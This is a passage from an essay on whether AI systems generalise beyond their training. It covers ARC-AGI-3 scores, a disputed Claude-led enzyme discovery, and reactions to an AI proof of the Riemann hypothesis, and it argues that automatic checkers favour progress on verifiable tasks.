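François Chollet, who thinks we should look for interpolation along the data manifold, has long argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one person plays a new board game well after ten games and another needs ten thousand to play equally well, they are equally skilled, but the first learned much more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard the tasks were. Solving the Riemann hypothesis would show extraordinary skill, but to judge a system's intelligence by this definition, we would also need to know how much prior knowledge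 and experience it took to acquire that skill.

His ARC-AGI tests try to limit how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge and experience. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that the largest shape turns red. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the solver needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions. A player must discover by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need.

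When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

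Astra and its adapted setup together produced the perfect score. If the adaptation only removed an obstacle, such as an awkward way of passing messages to the model, then 70.3 per cent understates what Astra can learn. But if the setup's designers built in knowledge of how such games tend to work, they deserve some of the credit, as did the designer who gave a network *t*² for the falling stone. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by freezing the setup and trying it on kinds of games its designers had never seen.

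Even the standard score is hard to interpret under Chollet's own definition, because developers had eight months to train models on similar games, and any such training counts as experience. Still, a stored solution wouldn't help with an unfamiliar game, and a score of 70 per cent is far too high to come from blind trial and error.

In 2024 Chollet said that language models work by "memorization and interpolation". He revised this view that December, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test. He wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models couldn't, and suggested that it did so by searching through possible lines of reasoning while it worked on a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025*, a January 2026 report he co-wrote, still held that the reasoning of the best models was limited by how well their knowledge covered the subject. The report came out before the results on ARC-AGI-3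 and the Riemann hypothesis.

### An enzyme that someone may have found first

In mathematics it is usually clear whether anyone has published an answer, but it can be much harder to show that a discovery was new to the system that made it. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. As Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains, the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. In one system, from viruses that infect bacteria, an enzyme already known to biologists sat beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats.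 The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the enzyme system. He had worked on it for four years, often using Claude, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). His private Claude account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. Hunt's CNN article, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), quotes him as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He doesn't allege deliberate copying and says he can't demonstrate that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that earlier knowledge and human direction contributed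 more than the company implied.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The company's research paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, adds evidence from the search itself. The agents' transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA and remarking on the unusual repeats. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

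That is good evidence that Claude noticed the repeats in the sequence rather than naming a system it remembered. It is weaker evidence about why the agents were looking there, because a biologist who had heard that some reverse transcriptases sit beside strange repeats would also find them by inspecting the DNA. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

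The dispute also confuses who found the system first with whether the discovery was new to Claude. Mestre may well have found it first, which matters for scientific credit, but the discovery was still new to Claude if his drafts never reached the model or the people directing it. The most direct test would be Feldman's comparison of models trained with and without the documents in question, but this would be extremely expensive. A search of the training data for Mestre's drafts, together with a full record of the instructions the agents received, would settle most of the question. Only Anthropic could do the search, and comparing Claude's discovery with Mestre's work would also require his unpublished research.

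Even if the finding was entirely new to Claude, it would be only modest evidence of extrapolation, because biologists already knew from CRISPR that repeats beside an enzyme gene can be important. Claude would have recognized a familiar kind of clue in data that nobody had examined closely enough.

### How people read the discoveries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks the Riemann proof removes one excuse for discounting AI's successes in mathematics. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that people could reasonably wonder whether AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This is a good answer to the worry about selection, but it doesn't address whether the proof recombines known ideas, since people chose the problem for its difficulty and fame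 without knowing what a proof would contain. Shankar's judgment about the unit distance proof more directly supports the view that models go beyond what they learned, because he had read the argument and could say which step was ingenious.

An article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) takes nearly the opposite view of the same proof. It says that the model, being a language model, was "of course" working with ideas that mathematicians had already explored, and that it added persistence and a willingness to suppose that Erdős was wrong. According to Scientific American, several of the experts OpenAI consulted noted that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. Such proofs usually need wholly new insights.

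The list of ingredients largely supports this, but the "of course" assumes an answer to the question the proof was supposed to help decide. Much of the human mathematics that people admire also applies known tools to a new area. If that counts as interpolation, the word no longer distinguishes the model from the mathematicians who failed to find the counterexample. If it doesn't, a critic has to say, before the next proof appears, which kind of step would count as extrapolation.

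The distinction has been of little use for prediction. Gowers expects any remaining advantage of human mathematicians to be in efficiency, and doubts that anyone will find something people can do that current models can't do in principle. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than expected. A week before Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters on the website Metaculus were still predicting one in about 2035, and Tao had speculated about 2050.

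Yudkowsky instead bases his prediction on whether an answer can be tested. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also treat testing as central in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

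One reason for such a gap is simple arithmetic. Suppose a system has a one in a thousand chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt. After 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is

1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 99.3%

and a program like Lean can pick it out. Without a checker, the valid proof would be lost among thousands of plausible failures. Developers can use the same checker in training, by rewarding the attempts that pass. A wedding plan has no equivalent of Lean, and neither does a proposed explanation of what the repeats beside the enzyme are for, which biologists will have to test in the laboratory.
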